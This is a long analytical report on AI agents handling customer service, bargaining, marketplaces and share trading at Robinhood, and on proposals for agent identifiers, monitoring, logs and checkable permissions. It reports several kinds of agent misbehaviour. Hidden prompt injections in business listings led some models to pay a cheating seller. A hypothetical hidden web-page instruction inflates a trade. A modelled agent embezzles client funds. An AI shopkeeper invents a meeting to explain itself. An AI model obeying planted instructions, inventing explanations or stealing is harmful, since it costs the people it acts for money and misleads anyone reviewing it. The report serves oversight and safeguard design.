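These percentages don't translate directly into error rates at a help desk. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and the models had no tools and no conversation to manage. Misread images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, but most customer service is in writing. The nine best models passed between 83 and 97 per cent of the groups that used only text.

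### Confidence, varied paths and live customers

Asking an agent to rate its confidence is a crude way to predict failure. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can do better, and a firm could train separate software to spot doubtful conversations or have a second model review them. Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings because most deployers can't see inside the models they rent, and the alternatives cost money or need labelled data. That is a fair reason, but if the ratings don't separate successes from failures, this shows only that agents' assessments of their own work are unreliable. An airline might still predict failures from the type of request. The agent also gives its rating after it has finished, so the rating can prompt a review of a wrong refund but can't stop the agent from issuing it.

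I doubt that calibration tests would have detected the Air Canada chatbot's failure, although the paper cites it as one they would have caught. If the chatbot used prewritten replies, it had no confidence estimates to test. If it was a language model working from an outdated policy document, that document would have justified high confidence in the wrong answer. Checking the chatbot's answers against the current policy is simpler and doesn't depend on its confidence estimates.

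Taking a different route to the same result may also be harmless. An agent can look up the flight before or after it asks about luggage, but it should check a caller's identity before it changes the booking. The measure of order treats both variations alike. The researchers accept that some deployers will want to leave these measures out. For customer service, it would be more useful to check activity logs for the few steps whose order matters.

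A more basic objection is that none of this will matter once agents are accurate enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan agree in principle in *New Paper*, an article for general readers, but they put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. An airline with a million customer conversations a year would have 10,000 failures at 99 per cent accuracy and ten at 99.999 per cent. Such rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 conversations, a firm would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. The Princeton team ran 130 standard airline conversations per model.

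The authors calculate that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising at a constant rate. They don't expect that rate to continue, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

The most serious doubt is whether the simulated customers behave like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once, were rarely unsure, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. The researchers call this an "easy mode", and the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

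*UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example in which the simulated customer supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it, which spoils a task designed to test whether the agent will ask. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Researchers have tried to make the simulations harder. According to *CAST* (2026), one extension of the test, τ-trait, has 218 tasks and more varied customer personalities, and adds telecoms and online healthcare.

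The human participants' ratings of the service had little to do with whether the agent passed the database check. A customer may be annoyed by a correct refund that took 20 questions, or satisfied with a polite refusal. Simulated customers gave higher ratings than people did. Real customers may be harder still to serve, because the participants were playing a part and had none of their own money at stake. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, did much worse with newspaper reporters than with the company's own staff. A deployer should treat a τ-bench score as optimistic, though it may still help to compare two agents.

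Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the US standards agency to include repeated runs, reworded requests and confidence checks in its guidance on testing language models. It also calls for testers to release full transcripts, because accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the wrong charges and refunds. It argues that the standard for reliability should be higher when nobody reviews the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be useful to an employee who reads its drafts, but not if its answers go straight to customers.

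The researchers suggest that firms set minimum scores an agent must reach before it is put to work, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. They also suggest that each firm build tests from its own cases. An airline could use past questions about refunds, ask each one several times in different wordings, and check the answers against its current policy. Neither the researchers nor the tribunal specified a minimum score, so it is still unclear how many wrong answers a firm can tolerate and still claim to have taken reasonable care.

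## Agents bargaining for people in an experimental marketplace

Someone whose agent sells a used bicycle for $38 can't easily tell whether the agent did well, because a used bicycle has no correct price, whereas an airline can check a chatbot's answer about refunds against its written policy. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings to see how bargaining between agents would turn out. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that people represented by a weaker model got worse prices and showed little sign of noticing.

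### One market run four times

Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into custom instructions for each person's agent. Everyone had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

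The agents traded on Slack. Software gave them turns at random. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal once trading began. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one the owner already had.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed. In the real market, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

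The other markets showed what a better model was worth.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Chance of so large a gap if the model made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Share of listed items sold | 7 percentage points higher | 6% |
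| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | 38% |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of about $2.50 was about a fifth of a typical price. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and accepted $35.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but it couldn't randomise which deals went through. Part of the price gap may therefore come from Opus finding more interested buyers, which would still benefit the person it represented. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to create a competitive market. The company sells both models, and the result favours the more expensive one.

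### A disadvantage that only the parallel markets revealed

In the survey, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near 4, but satisfaction ratings hardly differed between the two models either.

Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, without knowing which model had acted for them in each. Seventeen ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to favor the same model for the result to meet the usual standard of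 statistical significance.

That is weak evidence that people could tell the difference, but it doesn't prove they couldn't, because a group of 28 is too small to reveal a mild preference. Someone who ranked Haiku first may not have been mistaken, because the agents bought different things in each market, and a person might reasonably prefer a book they wanted to a few extra dollars.

The disadvantage was hard to see partly because the sums were small. The average person took part in five or six deals in the real market, so a weaker model, at about $2.50 a deal, would have cost that person around $14. The owner of the bike, looking only at the Haiku sale, would have seen a price of $38, which seems reasonable for a broken bike, and no sign that the same buyer would pay $65. The parallel markets showed the higher price. They also let Anthropic compare prices for 161 items that sold more than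 once, enough for much of the luck in individual deals to cancel out. One person's five or six deals would have been too few for this comparison.

An ordinary user takes part in only one market. For a common item, such as a two-year-old phone, the user can look up what similar items recently sold for. Such prices are much less useful for something like the hand-painted jack-o'-lantern that one participant sold.

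A seller can also work out how much of the range between their minimum price and the asking price the agent captured. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted $30 and told the agent to ask $75. A sale at $65 captures $35 of the $45 range, or 78 per cent, while a sale at $38 captures 18 per cent. The owner has to set the asking price, because an agent that opens too low, as Haiku may have done with the ruby, shrinks the range and scores better than it should.

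A log of offers would also help, because it would show how many buyers the agent contacted and whether it took the first bid. For an expensive purchase, the user could ask a second agent for a quote before committing to the first agent's deal.

Few people will do this for a $12 item, so most will depend on tests by others. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, from benchmarks and word of mouth, but warn that developers may game the benchmarks. Project Deal suggests that word of mouth will be a poor guide to price, since Haiku's users were about as satisfied as everyone else.

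A marketplace could run a test like Anthropic's on its own customers by assigning them models at random. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent supplied by a platform may steer people towards what suits the platform. So the platform, which has the best data on its agents, may have reasons not to publish it.

### Instructions to bargain hard

One participant asked to come across as "nice and not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Items from aggressive sellers were about five percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but chance could easily explain both differences.

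Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. However, setting a high asking price is itself a way of bargaining hard, so the adjustment may have removed the effect of the one instruction that worked.

Anthropic also didn't assign these instructions at random. Claude read the interviews afterwards and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and they may have differed from the rest in what they owned or expected. With 69 participants, Anthropic could have missed a modest effect. It acknowledges some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

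The agents could follow instructions about style. A participant named Rowan asked the agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled over the folding bike in character, including tears.

### Fast replies and false credentials

All the agents in Project Deal came from one company and represented colleagues. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market of strangers. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 competing businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

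A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal cost $15 on average, a customer who bought a suitable one for $14 gained $30 − $14, or $16. A customer who paid $12 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating lost $12.

The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, so they could calculate the best possible purchase for each customer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that ideal when they received a list of the three best matches. The leading commercial models did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

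Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. Going from three results to 100 cut the customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

Part of the reason may be that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever. For most models, replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This does customers no harm when the offers are equal, but if agents also do it when a better offer is on its way, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from lowering its prices or improving its food.

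Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses cheat. These businesses' descriptions claimed Michelin recognition, quoted invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or contained text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

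These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may resist manipulation better. But a customer would have had trouble noticing the differences among the models tested. Someone who ate a decent meal at a restaurant with a fake award would have no reason to suspect that another agent would have ignored the award and found a cheaper place.

### What disclosure does to a market

An obvious remedy is to tell people which model represents them. Anthropic didn't test this, and before the experiment a seller would have learned very little from the name "Haiku". The name became useful once Anthropic had measured how much money users lose on each deal when Haiku represents them.

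A seller who is told which model represents a buyer could use that information to pick out buyers who are easy to pressure. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although those averages cover different goods.

Such labels can also divide a market, as they did in *Diagon* once agents could see one another's model families. The market had 25 agents, five from each of five families, that hired one another for work such as data analysis and document editing. It ran for 24 rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times. An agent that dealt only with its own family would give up 20 of its 24 possible partners.

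The family was also a poor guide to the quality of the work, because agents in the same family had different specialist skills and each contractor chose how powerful a model to use for the job. Agents still acted on the family label, perhaps because it was easy to compare.

Buyer agents couldn't always judge the quality of work even after it was finished. A contractor was guaranteed half the agreed price, and the buyer decided on the rest after inspecting the work. Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for middling work, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Buyers also underpaid for 14 per cent of the work that met an adequate standard. Instructing agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently fix this. Independently testing the finished work would address the problem more directly than labelling the worker.

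Letting customers see more prices can change a market too. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that sold an identical product for a year. Each unit cost the firms $1, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. The table shows the results when each customer could see three of the firms.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of cost |
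|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini and GPT undercut one another until they were selling below cost, whereas other pricing experiments found collusion. The survivors then charged far more than Sonnet's firms did. When customers could see all five prices, more than 65 per cent of firms failed, whichever model ran them, even when all five firms had instructions to keep their prices above cost.

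The simulation exaggerates the danger. Each combination had only three runs, so 87 per cent means 13 firms out of 15. A tax also took 5 per cent of each firm's cash every day. With that tax and the $2 daily overhead, a firm that started with $500 and sold nothing would run out of money in about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Real shops can save for a price war, and they rarely sell identical goods. The result is a reason to test a price-comparison feature with the agents that will use it, but it is weak support for hiding prices from shoppers.

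### Reputation when a new name costs nothing

Buyers who can't judge quality directly often rely on a seller's record. Karten and colleagues tested this in a second market, where 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers. A single cheat controlled three, six or nine of the sellers, gave each a different name and writing style, and advertised poor cars as better ones. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten votes. When the reputation of one of the cheat's sellers fell below 0.3, the cheat replaced that seller with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

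The cheat took less than 5 per cent of revenue with three false sellers and 10 to 17 per cent with nine, a small share for someone running three quarters of the shops. But buyers also became warier, and bids per round fell from about ten to six.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores, while the false sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers saw these scores but didn't use them systematically. When the researchers told the buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation, the cheat's share of revenue fell by about 30 per cent in the test with six false sellers.

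The weakness in this market is the fresh start at 0.8. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained the underlying problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They model traders who meet a new partner each round. If both are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

When traders must keep their names, others can punish a cheat in the next round, so traders do better by being honest. If traders can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Over two rounds, an honest trader earns 1 + 1 = 2. One who cheats in the first round and returns under a new name earns 2 + 1 = 3 if people welcome newcomers, but only 2 − 1 = 1 if the next partner takes advantage of the newcomer. Established traders therefore have to treat newcomers badly enough to make a new name unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call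 accepting this treatment "paying one's dues". On a real site, the dues might be lower prices for a new seller or slower delivery for a new buyer.

Veterans exploit honest newcomers too, which reduces the total gain from trade. Two honest traders gain 2 between them, but when a veteran exploits a newcomer, the veteran gains 2 and the newcomer loses 1, for a total of 1. If a tenth of traders leave each round and newcomers replace them, a large market loses about 5 per cent of its potential value. The loss rises to about 11 per cent if a fifth leave.

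Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than one that burdens newcomers. Everyone could instead stop cooperating whenever anybody cheats, which would deter cheating without burdening newcomers. But in a large market somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

A marketplace can charge for new names instead. But a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat will keep out poorer honest traders.

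A long record doesn't make an agent safe either. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles more of its clients' money as its reputation grows. Honest work earns a fee each period, and running off with the money earns more at once but destroys the reputation. For an agent whose reputation changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

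share it can steal > fee ÷ (1 − weight on the next period)

The weight is how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. Suppose the agent can steal 70 per cent of the money, its fee is 6 per cent and the weight is 0.9. An agent that handles $1,000 a period can take $700 now, while its future fees are worth $60 ÷ 0.1, or $600. If it handles $10,000, the figures are $7,000 and $6,000, so the net gain from cheating grows from $100 to $1,000. With a weight of 0.95, the fees are worth twice as much, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. The result depends heavily on the agent's patience, which a client cannot easily observe.

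A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can make honesty more profitable than cheating. With a $200 deposit on the $1,000, cheating brings in only $500. If locking up the deposit costs the agent $4 a period, its honest earnings are worth $56 ÷ 0.1, or $560. Gatta and colleagues warn that a deposit also makes honest work less profitable, so a very large one could defeat its purpose.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given market. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and signs the new name without seeing it, using a standard encryption technique. The person stays anonymous but can't return under a second certified name. People could still trade under uncertified names, though others would have good reason to distrust anyone who did.

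If a marketplace required such a name from the person behind each agent, the used-car cheat's nine sellers would share one bad record. But a lasting name doesn't guarantee the agent's quality, because an owner could replace Opus with Haiku overnight and keep the reputation that Opus had earned.

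## Robinhood's trading agents and proposals for identifying and logging agents

In May 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage with about 29 million customers, began letting AI agents trade shares with people's savings. A customer could connect an agent built by another company to a separate brokerage account and leave it to buy and sell. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, but if a trade leads to a dispute, the customer, the company behind the agent and the broker each hold only part of the evidence.

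### How an agent places an order

The service launched on 27 May. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use external software. The customer adds Robinhood's web address to an AI application such as ChatGPT or Claude and signs in, and Robinhood gives the application a set of tools. To place an order, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and gives details such as the company and the amount. The application sends the message to Robinhood and passes the reply to the model.

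Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the early months. Seven provide information, such as prices, holdings and past orders. The other three simulate an order, place one and cancel one. The simulation returns warnings, but nothing in the list requires an agent to run it before placing a real order.

The main safeguard is the separate account, because the agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there. But a connected agent can see the balances, holdings, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer who deposits $500 limits the possible loss to $500, but may still show an AI company the details of a $200,000 portfolio.

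A deposit also doesn't limit how often the agent trades. Suppose an agent starts with $5,000, buys and sells with the whole balance ten times a day, and loses 0.1 per cent each time because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. After 50 trading days it has about $3,030 left, although no single trade cost more than $5. The customer would have received 1,000 notifications, since Robinhood sends one for every trade (Robinhood, 2026). The app also shows the agent's activity and its profit or loss.

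Customers can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood describes this as a way to pause trading and does not mention orders the agent has already placed. European rules, by contrast, require trading firms to have a kill switch that also cancels pending orders. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that an agent's strategy may be difficult to stop in real time.

At launch, customers could require their approval for every purchase an agent made with a Robinhood credit card. For share trades, Robinhood promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Such a preview depends on the agent, and a customer who had told it to act without asking would not get one. Approval enforced by the broker is a stronger safeguard, because the order can't go through until the customer responds.

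### From early adopters to the app

Robinhood first aimed the service at people who already used agents. Its product vice-president, Abhishek Fatehpuria, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to learn from early adopters who brought their own tools. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, about 0.5 per cent of all customers.

Robinhood (2026) reported that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses may not be trades, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes them as transactions. The total is about 200 uses a day for each account. An agent that checked prices every two minutes during the six and a half hours of the main trading day would use the price tool 195 times without placing an order.

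On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, a version built into its app that requires no outside software. Customers name the agent and choose a model. The choices in the demonstration Roberts saw were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many beginners will probably start with Luna because it is free until the end of the year. However, Luna was far less consistent than the best models in Google's test, which included many pictures.

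Customers of the new version approve each trade unless they switch approvals off, and they can limit how much the agent trades at a time. In late October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as coming soon. This feature would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Customers who want trades overnight will have to switch approvals off or be awake to approve them. Even during the day, someone who approves 20 trades may stop reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with a list of 711 warnings.

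Agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency as well as shares, according to Finder, a product comparison site. With ordinary shares, the customer can lose no more than the deposit. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If agents are allowed to use those strategies, the separate account no longer limits the customer's loss to the deposit.

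### Hedge-fund tools for small accounts

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presents agents as a way to give ordinary customers tools that only hedge funds, banks and specialist trading firms used to have. The claim has some merit. An agent can do work that few people with $5,000 could hire someone to do, such as reading company reports all night, following a plan when the owner might panic, and rebalancing a portfolio the owner would have neglected.

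However, the tools cost the same for a small account as for a large one. Robinhood sells agents access to outside data for $5 to $30 a month per source. One $30 subscription costs $360 a year, so a strategy trading a $5,000 account has to earn an extra 7.2 per cent a year to cover it. Customers also pay to use the model, except with Luna during the free period. Company executives told Roberts that this cost would be negligible for most transactions.

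More trading may not be good for customers either. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4 per cent a year, while the market returned 17.9 per cent. Commissions explain part of that gap, and Robinhood doesn't charge them on shares. But the company wants to be the best place for active traders, and an agent makes it very easy to trade often.

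Professional traders also have other people to check their work, such as the independent risk staff that European rules require. The app doesn't supply reviewers, so a Robinhood customer writes, approves and monitors the strategy alone. Finder calls the service powerful but best used only with money the customer can afford to lose.

Nobody has published a comparison of the returns on the 150,000 accounts with those of similar customers who trade for themselves. That comparison would settle the argument, and Robinhood has the data to make it.

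### Responsibility for a customer's agent

Robinhood's disclosures state that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. The customer accepts all the risk of their orders. Executives told Roberts that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and compared an agent's suggestions to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend.

The comparison with a friend works reasonably well for an agent that a customer brings from elsewhere. It is weaker for Robinhood Agents, because the broker supplies the list of approved models, the trading tools and the choice of paid subscriptions. The difference matters legally because an SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or strategy. Whether the rule covers an agent's suggestion depends on whether the suggestion counts as the broker's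 recommendation.

On 23 June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about these disclaimers. Their 13 questions included whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required order limits, approvals or transaction logs (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They also complained that AI firms had operated largely outside securities regulation.

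The members asked for written answers by 31 July. Two months after that deadline, Roberts still found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trades went wrong.

Before Robinhood's launch, Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. A bank that trades with its own algorithm is clearly responsible under this principle. Robinhood, however, can argue that the customer is the one who deploys an outside agent. That argument is harder to make about the version in Robinhood's app, and a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar one when Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot on its website.

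The letter also raised the possibility that agents with similar training would buy or sell together and make prices more volatile. The risk depends on how much money the agents control, which Robinhood hasn't disclosed. If the 150,000 accounts held $1,000 each, the total would be $150 million. Trades of that size would barely affect the share price of a company like Apple, but could easily move that of a very small company. Different applications often run on the same few models, so connecting agents from many companies reduces the risk less than one might expect.

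Robinhood also plans to let agents trade futures and event contracts, which are derivatives overseen by another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC (2026) held its first public forum on agentic finance on 28 October. One of the two sessions covered whether and how its rules apply when agents trade for other people, and the agenda included no proposal for a new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks, and that he asked the industry for suggestions.

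### A disputed order for Ford shares

Suppose a customer has $20,000 at Robinhood, including $5,000 in the account for an outside agent. The customer types, "Put a fifth of my portfolio into Ford", expecting the agent to buy $1,000 of shares, but it buys $4,000. Ford falls 10 per cent that week, so the customer loses $400 instead of $100 and wants the other $300 back.

At least three explanations are plausible. The agent could see all the customer's accounts, so the model may have taken a fifth of $20,000. A web page about Ford may have contained hidden text telling AI agents to put 80 per cent of their available money into the shares, which also comes to $4,000. Or the customer may have raised the amount later in the conversation and forgotten.

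| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's instruction | Customer and AI company | The original wording and any later change |
| Web pages the agent read | AI company, if it kept copies | Whether one contained hidden instructions |
| The model's output | AI company | How the model arrived at $4,000, if it wrote the steps down |
| The tool call | AI company and Robinhood | A request to buy $4,000 of Ford shares |
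| The order record | Robinhood and customer | The time, the price and the number of shares |

Robinhood's records would be the same under all three explanations. Robinhood could see that the agent had looked up the customer's other accounts, but an agent might do that before any order. At launch, Robinhood promised that its support staff could "review exactly what you asked the agent to do". But MCP's designers intended the full conversation to stay with the AI application, so Robinhood would normally receive only the tool calls. Unless the application included the customer's instruction in a call, staff would need to get it from the customer or the AI company. Staff are better placed to review instructions given to Robinhood Agents, because those conversations take place in Robinhood's own app.

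The AI company could read the conversation and the model's output, but it would not know what happened to the order after Robinhood's last reply or what the customer did in the Robinhood app. If the customer used Cursor, a coding application that runs other firms' models, Cursor's maker and the model's developer could hold different records. Either company may delete its records before the dispute begins.

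The customer can copy the conversation and download the order history, but usually can't see the application's hidden instructions, the exact version of the model or everything the model generated before it placed an order. Asking the agent why it bought $4,000 of shares won't help much, because an agent can invent an explanation. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, explained its strange behaviour by describing a meeting that never took place.

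To find the cause, someone would have to combine records from at least two companies, and neither has an obvious duty to share its records with the other. Robinhood has little reason to investigate, because its terms put the loss on the customer.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to make such cases easier to investigate in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024).

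An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. It can come with a card that describes the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people or firms responsible for it. In the Ford case, an identifier on the tool call would let Robinhood ask the right company about the right session. MCP already has applications send their name and version when they connect, but they don't have to include the model, and Robinhood has to rely on what they report.

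In real-time monitoring, software checks the agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks suspicious ones. A check at Robinhood could have held the order because it would use 80 per cent of the account. A check at the AI company could have looked for hidden instructions in the web page. Monitoring is much less useful against harm that builds up slowly, such as the losses in the $5,000 account, which were never more than $5 at a time.

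Chan and colleagues also propose activity logs, with more detail where an agent can do more damage. Most of the records in the Ford case exist, at least for a while, but nothing links them. If the AI company attached a reference number to the customer's instruction and included it in the tool call, and Robinhood copied it into the order record, an investigator could match all three without any one company holding them all.

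Someone who runs an open model at home could leave out these safeguards, but Chan and colleagues point out that the firms supplying computing power or tools could refuse to serve agents without them. Robinhood is one of those firms. It can't inspect a model on a customer's laptop, but every order has to pass through it, and it can reject an order without an identifier.

Logs also have limits that better engineering won't remove. The steps a model writes down aren't always the ones that produced its answer, and even a perfect record of the Ford conversation wouldn't settle whether "my portfolio" meant $5,000 or $20,000.

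### Borrowing from the law of agency

For centuries, people have hired others to buy and sell for them, and courts have decided the resulting disputes over vague instructions. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this body of law to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2026).

In US law, a human agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. If a human broker had bought $4,000 of Ford, a court would ask whether the broker could reasonably have read "a fifth of my portfolio" as covering all the customer's accounts. Apparent authority protects the other party to a deal. If the customer's conduct gives Robinhood good reason to believe that the agent may place orders, the customer is bound by them even if the agent misunderstood. A customer who signs in and connects an agent has more or less given Robinhood that reason,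 so agency law might protect Robinhood much as its disclaimer does.

A customer can sue a human agent who exceeded their authority, but can't sue software, which has no money and isn't a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the software agent is the customer's own tool, and a customer with a complaint about it would need a separate claim against its developer, perhaps for a defective product.

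Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as agents that know more than their principals, have wide discretion or serve someone else's interests. The usual solutions work less well on software. An employer can offer a human agent a bonus or threaten dismissal, but these incentives have little effect on a model, and a person can't closely supervise software that acts thousands of times a day. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure based on three principles: visibility into what agents do, liability for the harm they cause, and inclusivity, which means that agents should serve society's interests as well as their users'. Kolt also co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, so the two works don't provide independent support for visibility.

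### Permission that a computer can check

A record of an agent's actions helps after a disputed trade has been made, while authorisation, which a 2026 World Economic Forum playbook discusses, could prevent the trade. When a customer connects an agent to Robinhood, the sign-in establishes whose agent it is and which account it may use, but not what the customer wants it to buy.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons to AI agents. An agent would carry three credentials, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent and one stating what the user has allowed it to do. The paper also suggests translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can inspect.

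For the Ford order, the AI application might turn the customer's sentence into "buy Ford, no more than $1,000, before Friday" and ask the customer to confirm it. Robinhood's computers would then reject an order for $4,000, whether it came from a misreading or a hidden instruction. If the application wrote $4,000 in the translation itself, the customer could notice the mistake before the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. The customer digitally signs a "mandate" that describes what the agent may buy, and the shop can keep it as evidence.

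This works well for amounts, dates and company names, but badly for an instruction such as "sell if the news looks bad", and being able to give instructions like that is a major reason to use a language model. A customer could still set a firm limit on a vague instruction, for example by letting the agent judge the news but sell no more than $500 of shares a day.

### Work on standards in the United States and Singapore

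American bank supervisors left agentic AI out of their model guidance in April 2026, but the US standards agency, NIST, had already begun work on agents. In February, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with plans to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their agents, give them permissions and trace their actions back to a person. NIST invited comments on the paper, which imposed no requirements. The paper dealt mainly with agents that work inside an organisation, where one employer can set the rules for everyone, whereas the Ford dispute involves at least two companies and a private individual.

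Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published more practical advice in January 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy before using it, name the people accountable for it, decide which of its actions need human approval, and test and monitor it. It also warns that people come to trust automated systems too readily, which makes their approval less meaningful. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

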